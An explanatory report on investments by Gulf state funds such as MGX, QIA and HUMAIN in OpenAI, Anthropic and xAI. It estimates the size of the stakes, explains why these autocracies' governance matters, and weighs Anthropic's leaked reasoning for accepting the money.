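# Gulf state investment in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and whether it can shift control of them

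## What is sovereign capital, and why would an autocracy's money be different?

Sovereign capital is money that a state invests, usually through a fund it owns. Since 2024, investors that answer to the governments or ruling families of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These are American companies founded by private individuals, and they are called frontier labs because they train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and xAI makes Grok. xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026.

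That last fact matters in arguments about AI and political power. One reason for leaving advanced AI to companies is that a government that owned the most capable systems could use them for surveillance, censorship or war, and few outsiders could object. A company at least has to take account of courts, customers and regulators. This argument assumes that the company's owners are private. If one of them is a foreign state whose ruler faces no election, it becomes important how much the shares allow that ruler to decide, and what the ruler could obtain without them.

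### Why the labs need outside money

A lab trains a model by running huge amounts of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers, correcting the numbers step by step until the network predicts well. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the lab then needs more chips to answer customers' requests. This computing capacity, known as "compute", is the labs' main expense. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) put Anthropic's compute bill at $1.25 billion a month or more, or at least $15 billion a year. The figure does not separate training from serving customers. Building the data centres costs still more. Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026) puts the price of a single campus in Abu Dhabi at around $30 billion.

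A lab has to commit to much of this spending before it knows what customers will pay, and investors' money covers the gap between its spending and its revenue. One investor described Anthropic's position to Semafor as a delicate dance between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

A private company raises that money in funding rounds, selling new shares to a chosen group of investors. One or more of them lead the round, which usually means negotiating the price and buying a large part of the shares. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, as is customary, the investors in that round together received about 6.7% of the company. Because each round adds shares, an earlier investor who does not buy again ends up with a smaller percentage.

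Later the company may list on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), after which the general public can buy shares too. SpaceX did this in mid-2026. According to Zawya (2026), a Middle Eastern business news service, it offered about 555.6 million shares at $135 each to raise $75 billion. That price valued the whole company at roughly $1.77 trillion, so only about 4% of it was on sale. Earlier investors kept their shares, which now had a public price and which they could easily sell once any agreed holding period ended. OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning listings when Hancock wrote in June.

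### Who directs the Gulf investors

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, typically started with surplus revenue from oil, gas or the government budget. Examples are the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) and the Oman Investment Authority (OIA). A state-linked investor is a company or fund that a state or ruling family owns, funds or directs but that is not the official sovereign fund. Abu Dhabi's MGX and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and Kingdom Holding are state-linked investors, though some have much closer ties to their government than others.

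MGX has shares in all three labs. It came out of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, a government body that the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, set up in January 2024. The council announced MGX two months later, with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, as founding partners, according to UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). G42's past ties to China have worried Washington. MGX aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

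MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. He also chairs the council that created MGX and that develops Abu Dhabi's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, as the newspaper Aletihad has reported. The vice-chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs Mubadala and sits on G42's board. He also chairs the agency that gives the president strategic policy advice and serves as presidential envoy to China, according to a Milken Institute biography. These overlapping roles make it hard to separate the investor from the government. In a statement that the Abu Dhabi Media Office published, MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, described the aim as an "AI-focused investment powerhouse for Abu Dhabi".

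Qatar's hereditary ruler, the Amir, appoints QIA's board and chief executive, according to the fund's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), which compares its practices with a voluntary code for sovereign funds. He also chairs the Supreme Council for Economic Affairs and Investments, which supervises QIA and endorses its investment policy. Only he can order a withdrawal. The chief executive and staff manage the fund day to day, and QIA says the council's supervision does not conflict with their independence. The Amir named a new board in 2026, and its members include the finance minister, the minister of state for energy and the commerce minister (Doha News, 2026).

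The Saudi arrangement has fewer layers. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs PIF's board, and Yasir Al-Rumayyan is the fund's governor. In May 2025 the crown prince launched HUMAIN, a PIF-owned company that operates and invests across the AI industry, and he chairs it too (PIF, 2025).

Oman's fund is subordinate to the Council of Ministers. OIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025) describes a board that the sultan appoints and the finance minister chairs. Of the other four members, three are ministers or senior officials and one is an independent from Singapore. One of OIA's five legal objectives is to help carry out government policy in targeted economic sectors, though OIA says its investment decisions are commercial and free of government interference.

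Kingdom Holding is harder to classify. Its shares have traded in Riyadh since 2007. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a member of the Saudi royal family with no role in PIF's chain of command, owns 78.13% of them, and PIF owns 16.8%, according to an earlier report by Zawya. The company counts as state-linked because of the family and the PIF holding, but the ownership figures are not enough evidence to treat it as an arm of the Saudi government.

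### What the regime ratings measure

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on thousands of country experts, sorts states into four types, from most to least democratic: liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basic freedoms such as freedom of expression. The institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classified the UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman as closed autocracies for 2025. It also downgraded the United States, where the labs are based, from a liberal to an electoral democracy.

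Freedom House, an American organisation, scores each country out of 100, using questions worth up to four points each. Several questions concern institutions that might restrain a ruler.

| | Total (of 100) | Freely elected legislature (of 4) | Independent judiciary (of 4) | Free media (of 4) | Government openness (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qatar | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
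| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Freedom House rates the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia as Not Free. Its *United Arab Emirates* (2026) reports that seven hereditary rulers ultimately hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority, and that Abu Dhabi leads in practice. *Qatar* (2026) describes an emir who holds executive and legislative authority and ultimately controls the judiciary. *Saudi Arabia* describes an absolute monarchy in which voters elect no national official.

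### Why regime type might matter to a shareholder's behaviour

The argument for treating an autocracy's money differently is that its ruler can redirect a fund with few checks. Any state can change what its fund is for, but in a democracy the change normally takes a law or a budget vote, and the opposition hears about it. Qatar's Amir could replace QIA's leadership by decree, as he did with the board in 2026, and could have a council he chairs endorse a different investment policy. Judging by the low scores in the table, if a ruler told a fund to press a lab for a political favour, no parliament could summon the chairman, no court could be relied on to enforce the fund's mandate against the ruler, and local newspapers would be unlikely to print the story. The fund would therefore keep a promise to behave commercially only as long as the ruler wanted it to.

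In an autocracy, the person who chairs a state investment fund may also hold a senior government post. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX and advises on national security, and the Saudi crown prince chairs PIF and heads the government. The state's security services can therefore get whatever these investors learn or are owed without anyone else's approval, whereas a pension fund manager has no intelligence service to pass information to. This is an inference from the offices the two men hold, and it is not evidence that either has used the opportunity.

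There is plenty of evidence that autocrats use state assets for political ends, though the best examples come from outside the Gulf. Freedom House's annual global survey (2026) describes how Azerbaijan's ruling Aliyev family has steered contracts and senior jobs at the state oil company to loyalists, who then press their employees to back the ruling party at elections. This is domestic patronage through a state-run company, and a minority shareholder in an American lab has no such contracts or jobs to hand out. The case therefore supports the claim that autocrats use state assets politically, but leaves open whether a foreign shareholding would be much use to them.

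The opposing view is that Gulf funds want what other investors want. QIA writes that it decides on a "purely economic and financial basis without political considerations", and reports that the government has never withdrawn assets since the fund's creation in 2005. A self-assessment is weak evidence of motive, but the funds' investment record also suggests a financial one. PIF and Mubadala invested heavily in the first Vision Fund of the Japanese company SoftBank, a $93 billion pool that backed the office-sharing firm WeWork before its bankruptcy. Political power is an unlikely reason to invest in shared offices, and Hancock recounts that financial analysts criticised Gulf funds in those years for speculating. The AI bets have gone better. Kingdom Holding Company (2026) reported that the value of its SpaceX stake rose 62% in the first half of the year. A fund with returns like these has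 a lot to lose if labs and regulators come to see it as a political actor.

The other motive that the funds' defenders cite is diversification. For a portfolio manager, this means spreading risk, but for a Gulf government it means building an economy that can outlast oil. AI is central to that plan. Hancock gives targets for AI's contribution to national output of 12% in Saudi Arabia by the end of the decade and 40% in the UAE by 2031. Besides a rising share price, a state building an AI industry wants data centres, chips and access to models, and the labs are among the few companies that can help bring them. Even without hostile intent, that interest can pull against a lab's own judgement about where to build or whom to serve. This seems a more realistic worry than sabotage, and the returns argument does not answer it.

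### Singapore and Norway as comparisons

Gulf funds are not the only investors in the labs with a politician as chairman and an autocracy as owner. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, has been a lead investor in Anthropic. According to the research site Universal Asset Owners, the government wholly owns GIC, Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong chairs it, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong is deputy chairman. Nord and colleagues class Singapore as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections but lacks enough of the freedoms that would make them fair.

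The difference is that nobody can join or leave the board of GIC without the agreement of Singapore's president, an elected official who may not belong to a political party and who can demand any information needed to protect the reserves. According to IFSWF's *GIC Private Limited*, the constitution also limits what the government may spend to half of the long-term expected real return on the reserves. GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government’s Portfolio for the Year 2025/26* (2026) gives the fund's purpose as preserving and enhancing those reserves. These rules help stop a government from draining the reserves, but they would do less to stop it from privately trying to influence a company GIC had invested in.

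Norway, which V-Dem classifies as a liberal democracy, goes further. Parliament sets the framework for its oil fund, the central bank manages it, and the public can look up every company it holds shares in and how it voted those shares. The fund has refused to hold some companies on ethical grounds, so democratic owners also bring politics into investing, but they do so under published rules that voters can change. The companies it invests in are almost all listed, so it is an imperfect comparison for a buyer in private funding rounds.

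### Control, influence and leverage

Control is the power to decide a company's important matters, including who sits on its board. PIF owns HUMAIN and the crown prince chairs it, so the Saudi state controls HUMAIN. For reviews of foreign investments, American law defines control more broadly in some respects.

Influence is the ability to change a company's decisions without having the power to make them. QIA calls itself an "engaged and active shareholder" that votes its shares and tells portfolio companies what it expects of them. A company can refuse, and sometimes will, but its managers have to consider the request. OIA, by contrast, says it prefers to be a passive investor because it holds 2% or less of most of the listed companies in its portfolio.

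Leverage is influence that comes from giving or withholding something a company needs. A government that can speed up or hold back land, electricity and permits for a data centre has leverage over the companies that need it, even if it owns no shares in them. For example, G42 is developing the Abu Dhabi data centre campus with OpenAI and several other American and Japanese companies. The campus is planned to have up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Hancock reported that the first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026. Abu Dhabi also has a stake in OpenAI through MGX.

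## How much have Gulf states invested, and in which labs?

Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in all three labs. Qatar's QIA has bought into Anthropic and xAI, while the known Saudi and Omani purchases are all in xAI. Semafor concluded in June 2026 that the UAE had more exposure to the private AI companies than any other Gulf state.

A lab usually announces how much a funding round raised and who the main investors were, but not how much each one paid. The table below therefore shows the total for each round, of which the Gulf investor paid only part. The valuation is the price the round implied for the entire company. Private rounds are often lettered in order, so Series G comes after Series F.

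| Date | Investor | Lab | Round | Whole round | Investor's own amount, if known | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | MGX | OpenAI | Private round | $6.6bn | – | $157bn |
| Mar 2026 | MGX (a co-lead) | OpenAI | Private round | $122bn | – | $852bn |
| Sep 2025 | QIA | Anthropic | Series F | $13bn | – | $183bn |
| Feb 2026 | MGX (a co-lead) | Anthropic | Series G | $30bn | – | $380bn |
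| Feb 2026 | QIA | Anthropic | Series G | $30bn | – | $380bn |
| May 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | Series H | $65bn | – | $965bn |
| May 2026 | QIA | Anthropic | Series H | $65bn | – | $965bn |
| Nov 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | Stock market listing | $93.5bn | – | $1.1–1.5tn |
| Dec 2024 | QIA | xAI | Series C | – | – | – |
| Dec 2024 | OIA (Oman) | xAI | Series C | – | – | – |
| Dec 2024 | Kingdom Holding | xAI | Series C | – | – | – |
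| Sep 2025 | QIA | xAI | Private round | $10bn | – | $200bn |
| Early 2026 | MGX | xAI | Series E | $20bn | – | – |
| Early 2026 | HUMAIN | xAI | Series E | $20bn | $3bn | – |

No investor can have bought more than the total of a funding round, and each usually bought far less. The $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February 2026 paid for about 7.9% of the company. Anthropic's announcement of the round (2026) lists two leaders, five co-leads including MGX, and thirty other "significant investors" including QIA. Microsoft and Nvidia also contributed.

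### MGX in OpenAI

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives that round's total as $6.6 billion. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) describes the March 2026 round as MGX's fifth follow-on investment. MGX therefore bought OpenAI shares six times in about eighteen months, and the table shows only the first and the latest.

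The phrase "co-led the $122 billion round" overstates MGX's part in it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, which left $12 billion for everyone else. Over $3 billion of that came from individuals investing through banks (OpenAI, 2026). The remaining sum, less than $9 billion, was split among MGX, Microsoft, the four other co-leads besides SoftBank, and nineteen more institutions that OpenAI named. Even the whole of that sum would have bought MGX only about 1% of the company.

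MGX's actual purchase was probably much smaller. A week before the round closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that venture investors would put in about $10 billion, with MGX as one of five firms leading that portion. If those five had split it equally, each would have invested $2 billion, for less than a quarter of one percent of OpenAI. Nothing suggests they did, and other firms also took part, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of MGX's stake.

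MGX's earlier purchases may matter more to its total stake than its later ones, because the shares were cheaper. At the October 2024 valuation, $1 billion bought about 0.64% of OpenAI, compared with 0.12% in March 2026. Later rounds have diluted the early shares, and nobody outside the two companies can calculate MGX's total stake without knowing how much it spent each time.

### xAI, and HUMAIN's 0.24% of SpaceX

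Hancock writes that QIA, OIA and Kingdom Holding invested in xAI's Series C round in December 2024. QIA invested again in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025). MGX and HUMAIN joined the $20 billion Series E round, shortly before SpaceX absorbed xAI.

HUMAIN's stake is the only one that can be calculated directly. HUMAIN paid $3 billion, 15% of the xAI round. The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI* cites Bloomberg's figure of about 0.24% for HUMAIN's holding in the combined company. This fits a combined value of about $1.25 trillion, of which $3 billion is 0.24%.

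HUMAIN had described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. The merger with SpaceX gave it a stake of the same value in a far larger company, most of whose value lay in rockets and satellites, so its percentage became much smaller. SpaceX's stock market listing then reduced it slightly further. If SpaceX issued no shares beyond those it sold for $75 billion, HUMAIN's holding fell to about 0.23%. That holding would have been worth roughly $4.1 billion at the listing price, a paper gain of about a third in a few months.

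The merger also gave earlier SpaceX investors a stake in xAI. Hancock notes that two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, invested in SpaceX in 2022. If they still held SpaceX shares in early 2026, they gained a stake in xAI without choosing to invest in it.

### QIA and MGX in Anthropic

QIA (2025) announced its first investment in Anthropic on 2 September 2025, and Anthropic named it as a significant investor in the same $13 billion round. QIA invested again in February and May 2026. When Anthropic (2026) announced the May round, a $65 billion Series H, it named MGX among the significant investors but not QIA. Darasha, writing for Zawya, reported that QIA had taken part. An investor's absence from a lab's announcement is therefore poor evidence that it did not invest.

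MGX owned some Anthropic shares before it co-led the February round, Varghese writes, so its first purchase is missing from the table. MGX bought more in May and again when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares in that offering at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

The listing gave outsiders their first good means of estimating MGX's holding. On the first day of trading, 19 November, the shares closed at $97.17. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that at this price the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, meaning a paper profit on shares it still held. The gain on each share is the market price minus what MGX paid for it, so:

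number of shares = $20 billion ÷ ($97.17 − average price paid)

MGX would need 206 million shares to show a gain of $20 billion even if it had paid nothing for them. Because it did pay, it must own more than that, and the higher the price it paid per share, the more shares it must own.

Turning this into a percentage requires the total number of Anthropic shares, which has two reasonable estimates. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 16.9 billion. This total is probably "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees or to lenders whose loans convert into stock. The other estimate, about 13.3 billion, counts only existing shares. It is based on the final prospectus,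 the document a company gives investors before a listing, which put Amazon's 1.94 billion shares at 14.6% of existing shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Assumed average price paid | MGX's shares | Total MGX paid | Share of 16.9bn (fully diluted) | Share of 13.3bn (existing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (the minimum) | 206 million | $0 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
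| $20 | 259 million | $5.2bn | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| $30 | 298 million | $8.9bn | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| $40 | 350 million | $14.0bn | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| $57 | 498 million | $28.4bn | 2.9% | 3.7% |

The two share counts also explain the range of valuations in the investment table. At $83 a share, 13.3 billion shares are worth $1.1 trillion. Fortune magazine gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the same price, which implies about 18 billion shares. On that still larger count, MGX's minimum stake would be 1.1%.

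The most accurate row depends on when MGX bought most of its stake. Dividing the private valuations by 16.9 billion shares gives a price of about $22 a share in February and $57 in May. The February figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic had fewer shares then. MGX's spokesperson said that buying across several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive, which suggests that MGX bought a good part of the stake in February or earlier.

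MGX's budget also fits the lower rows better. The Circuit reported in February that the firm planned to invest up to $10 billion a year. An average price of $40 would mean it had put $14 billion into Anthropic alone, while it was also buying shares in OpenAI and xAI and paying for data centres. The plan was not a binding limit, however, and MGX has since raised more money.

*Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the venture firm Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion in Anthropic since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion. That is also a gain of around $20 billion. If MGX too paid about $6 billion, it owned about 268 million shares, or 1.6% of the fully diluted total. The best estimate of MGX's stake seems to be 1.5% to 2% of that total. The minimum is 1.2%, which rests only on MGX's own figure and the share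 count.

Even the top of that range is small compared with the holdings of Amazon and Google, which had 14.6% and 13.4% of the existing shares after the listing. The shares those two hold don't carry ordinary votes, so the size of a holding alone is weak evidence of power over the company.

### The 5% threshold

Gulf stakes have to be estimated mainly because American securities rules require little disclosure from small shareholders. A company going public must name in its prospectus anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Once the company is listed, any investor that passes 5% must report its stake. A state fund with less than 5% can own several billion dollars' worth of a lab without appearing in the company's list of major holders. At Anthropic's $1.1 trillion valuation, 5% of the existing shares would cost about $55 billion.

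The 5% threshold can be used to check the MGX estimate. Anthropic had at most 9.6 billion voting shares, excluding Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares, so MGX would have crossed the threshold at about 480 million. To own that many and have a gain of only $20 billion, it would have had to pay an average of about $55 a share, or nearly $27 billion in total. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that none of Anthropic's more than 400 venture investors owns over 5%, and that two prominent ones, Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures, each own less than 2%. MGX is not a typical venture firm, so this comparison is not conclusive, but a stake of between 1.5% and 2% would be consistent with those holdings.

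Some smaller stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX may yet become public, because both companies are now listed and large investment managers generally have to report their US-listed shares every quarter, whatever percentage they own. OpenAI is still private, so the public depends on what the company and its investors choose to announce.

### Money that arrives through other funds

Gulf money can also reach a lab through a venture capital fund, without the Gulf investor being named. Most venture capital firms invest money that comes mainly from limited partners, such as pension funds, universities, wealthy families and sovereign funds, which receive most of the profit. The firm, as general partner, chooses the companies and deals with them. When a venture fund buys shares in a lab, the lab announces the firm as its investor.

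A Gulf fund that supplied a fifth of the money in a venture fund owning 2% of a lab would have a claim on the profits from 0.4% of the lab, before fees, and no direct relationship with the lab. PIF and Mubadala held this kind of indirect stake in companies through SoftBank's first Vision Fund, but their money in that fund is not evidence that they own part of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI.

Hedge funds can hide their backers in the same way. *Gulf money quietly backing US activist hedge funds* (Essaid, July 2026) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, had reinterpreted its rules in a way that could publicly identify some of the region's most discreet investors. The report covered activist funds, which buy shares to press a company's managers for changes, and not the labs' own investors.

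At least one Gulf state very likely has indirect holdings through venture funds, beyond the purchases in the table, since Anthropic alone has hundreds of venture investors. The direct stakes therefore probably understate how much Gulf states would gain from the labs' success. They understate Gulf influence by much less, because a limited partner normally leaves decisions about each company to the fund's manager.

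### Whose money is in MGX's $49 billion fund?

MGX now also manages other investors' money. In June 2026 it closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion more than its target. By November the fund had invested in 14 companies, according to Varghese. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money came from sovereign funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi had not relied on outside investors in this way before.

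If MGX bought some of its Anthropic or OpenAI shares through the fund, part of the profit on them belongs to foreign pensioners, and perhaps part to other Gulf governments. The split between state and outside money is not public, and it is unclear which shares in the labs MGX bought through the fund and which it bought with its own capital. The estimate of 1.5% to 2% is therefore for MGX's holdings, and Abu Dhabi's own share of the profits could be lower.

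The outside money does not obviously reduce Abu Dhabi's influence over MGX. Sheikh Tahnoon still chairs the firm, and investors in a fund of this kind usually let its manager choose and handle the investments. The fund lets MGX buy a larger stake in a lab than Abu Dhabi alone would pay for. It also gives MGX a reason to behave commercially, because pension funds that lost money on a politically motivated investment would be unlikely to invest in its next fund.

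### Purchases and sales since November 2026

MGX bought shares in Anthropic's listing, and no Gulf investor appears to have sold any there. Existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's seven founders each sold about 3.38 million, which accounts for the whole total. Early investors customarily agree to keep their shares for some months after a listing, so a large sale by MGX or QIA before 2027 would be unusual. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), which reduced MGX's paper profit by at least $1.7 billion.

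Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, none of them from the Gulf: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The two sales together raised about $119.5 billion, more than the $108 billion raised across the three private rounds that QIA and MGX had joined. Zinner estimates that Anthropic keeps about $117 billion after costs and the founders' proceeds.

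OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December it had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Meanwhile it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed too little interest. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reported that it had raised about $11 billion so far.

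The delay may also hold up money that OpenAI has already announced. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into the $122 billion round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. MGX, which has come back five times, is probably worth more to OpenAI in these conditions than to Anthropic, which has just shown that it can raise over $100 billion without relying on any one Gulf fund.

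## Why did labs that warn about autocracy take the money?

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them. Nine months later he told his staff that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. OpenAI's Sam Altman had published a similar warning in July 2024, and MGX invested in OpenAI that October. Anthropic's reasoning is better documented than OpenAI's because someone leaked it.

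### From the FTX shares to the MGX rounds

In March 2024 the broadcaster CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for shares that FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, held in the company. This was Anthropic's first known decision about Gulf money. FTX had bought the shares, about 8% of Anthropic, for $500 million in 2021, and its bankruptcy managers sold them to repay customers. One of CNBC's anonymous sources said that Anthropic executives had cited national security, according to a summary by The Block, a crypto news site. The founders had the right to reject buyers but took no part in the fundraising, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which cited the same CNBC report.

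Anthropic treated Abu Dhabi differently. CNBC's sources said the company did not plan to object to other sovereign funds, including Mubadala. Court filings later that month showed that a Mubadala company, ATIC Third International Investment, was the largest buyer in the first sale of FTX's stake, paying about $500 million of the $884 million raised. That sale covered roughly two-thirds of the stake, so ATIC got about 3% of Anthropic. It is unclear whether Mubadala still has those shares. If it does, Abu Dhabi owns more of Anthropic than MGX's holding alone. If Mubadala passed them to MGX, which it co-founded, they would help explain MGX's large paper profit.

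Anthropic's reversal was narrower than some accounts suggest. Semafor wrote that the company initially ruled out "the region's money", but the 2024 reports mention only Saudi money. The bigger change was in who would receive the money. Mubadala's $500 million went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. In July 2025, WIRED published parts of a Slack message in which Amodei told employees that the company would now seek money from Gulf investors for itself.

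QIA invested about six weeks after the leak, as Anthropic became open to a kind of capital it had "previously ignored", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Amodei then discussed funding with MGX while touring the Middle East in October, and one source said MGX's chief executive attended the meeting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). MGX co-led the February 2026 round, and both funds bought more later.

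### What Amodei told his staff

Amodei began by estimating the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", which exceeded Anthropic's valuation at the time of $61.5 billion. Without access to it, he wrote, staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder". *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes him as saying that rivals were already gaining an advantage by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He argued that since nobody had stopped this race to the bottom collectively, Anthropic had to live with it as an individual company.

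He then tried to keep the investor from gaining leverage by having Anthropic accept only a "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" investment. He thought putting data centres in the region was more dangerous, because it would give authoritarian governments hardware that AI depends on.

Amodei also acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators", which he called a real downside. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He thought the prospect of investing in later rounds could give Gulf funds "some soft power". He also expected a "comms headache" because journalists are "always looking for hypocrisy", a remark that Tangermann quotes with little sympathy in *So Much for Ethical AI*.

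### How much did Anthropic need Gulf money?

Amodei had explained why labs need so much capital in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He estimated that the cost of building a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, but that labs' spending rises about tenfold because smarter models are worth more to customers. However cheap models become, the lab that spends more still gets the better one. If that is right, a lab that turns down a large source of money risks falling behind.

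It is less obvious that Anthropic needed Gulf money in particular. Days before the February 2026 round, MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). The round grew to $30 billion, so even $1 billion would have been about 3% of it. The more likely estimates of MGX's stake imply that it has paid no more than about $9 billion for all its Anthropic shares, while Anthropic raised $108 billion in its three private rounds from September 2025 to May 2026 alone. MGX's money therefore looks replaceable. QIA's contribution is unknown, and if it was large, Gulf money as a whole may have been harder to replace.

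Amodei did not have these figures in July 2025, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of what it is now. An extra bidder can also help a lab even if it buys little, because competition for the shares pushes up their price and lets the lab raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake. His claim was reasonable as a forecast, but the later rounds suggest that Anthropic could have stayed at the frontier without MGX.

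### Does "rivals will take it" justify taking it?

The technology analyst Evans (2025) summarised the message as a race for capital in which Amodei must take the money if others will, or fall behind. In a passage quoted by WIRED, Amodei defended this by arguing that a company can consistently say nobody should do something, then reluctantly do it too if that policy fails and everyone else does it. Similarly, many people vote for higher taxes but pay only what they owe.

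The principle is most convincing where one party's restraint would achieve nothing. MGX already owned shares in OpenAI, so a refusal by Anthropic would not have kept Abu Dhabi out of the industry. The principle is much less convincing about influence over Anthropic itself, because a fund can gain a shareholder's influence only by becoming a shareholder, and Anthropic could have prevented that by refusing, whatever OpenAI did.

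The principle would also seem to permit Anthropic to drop its safety tests or sell surveillance tools to a secret police force if a rival did. Amodei plainly did not believe that rivals' conduct could justify everything. According to WIRED, he thought most rivals were comfortable placing their largest training runs in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but he still opposed it. He treated shares and data centres differently because he thought selling shares did less harm. The case for taking the money therefore depends mostly on whether he was right about that, and rivals' behaviour is no evidence either way.

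Anthropic's case for taking the money also assumes, without saying so, that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Amodei offered some support for this in the CFR interview, where he said that other companies had copied Anthropic's policy of tightening safeguards as models become more dangerous. If a safety-minded lab can lead its competitors to adopt stronger safeguards, everyone benefits somewhat from keeping it competitive. But Altman and Musk can each say that the world needs their lab too. When every lab reasons this way, they all take the money, and the race to the bottom that Amodei complained about continues.

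A rule that bound every lab would remove the excuse. The labs could not easily write one themselves, because an agreement among competitors to boycott a group of investors might break antitrust law. The rule would probably have to come from a government, and in 2025 the American government was encouraging Gulf investment.

### Does a financial stake stay financial?

Amodei himself worried that getting the largest investments "might be difficult without agreeing to some of these other things". He described how a fund can influence a lab without a vote or a contract. A lab that expects to ask the same fund for more money has a reason not to upset it, and its executives may start avoiding decisions the fund would dislike, even if nobody asks them to.

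Anthropic's fundraising created the conditions for soft power. From September 2025 until its listing, the company was never more than about six months from its next sale of shares, and QIA and MGX both invested repeatedly. But soft power depends on how hard an investor is to replace, and dozens of others were competing for the same shares. Any soft power the funds had was probably greatest in late 2025, before Anthropic had shown how much it could raise elsewhere. No public report describes a Gulf fund asking Anthropic for a favour, though if Anthropic censored itself in the way Amodei described, there would be little to report.

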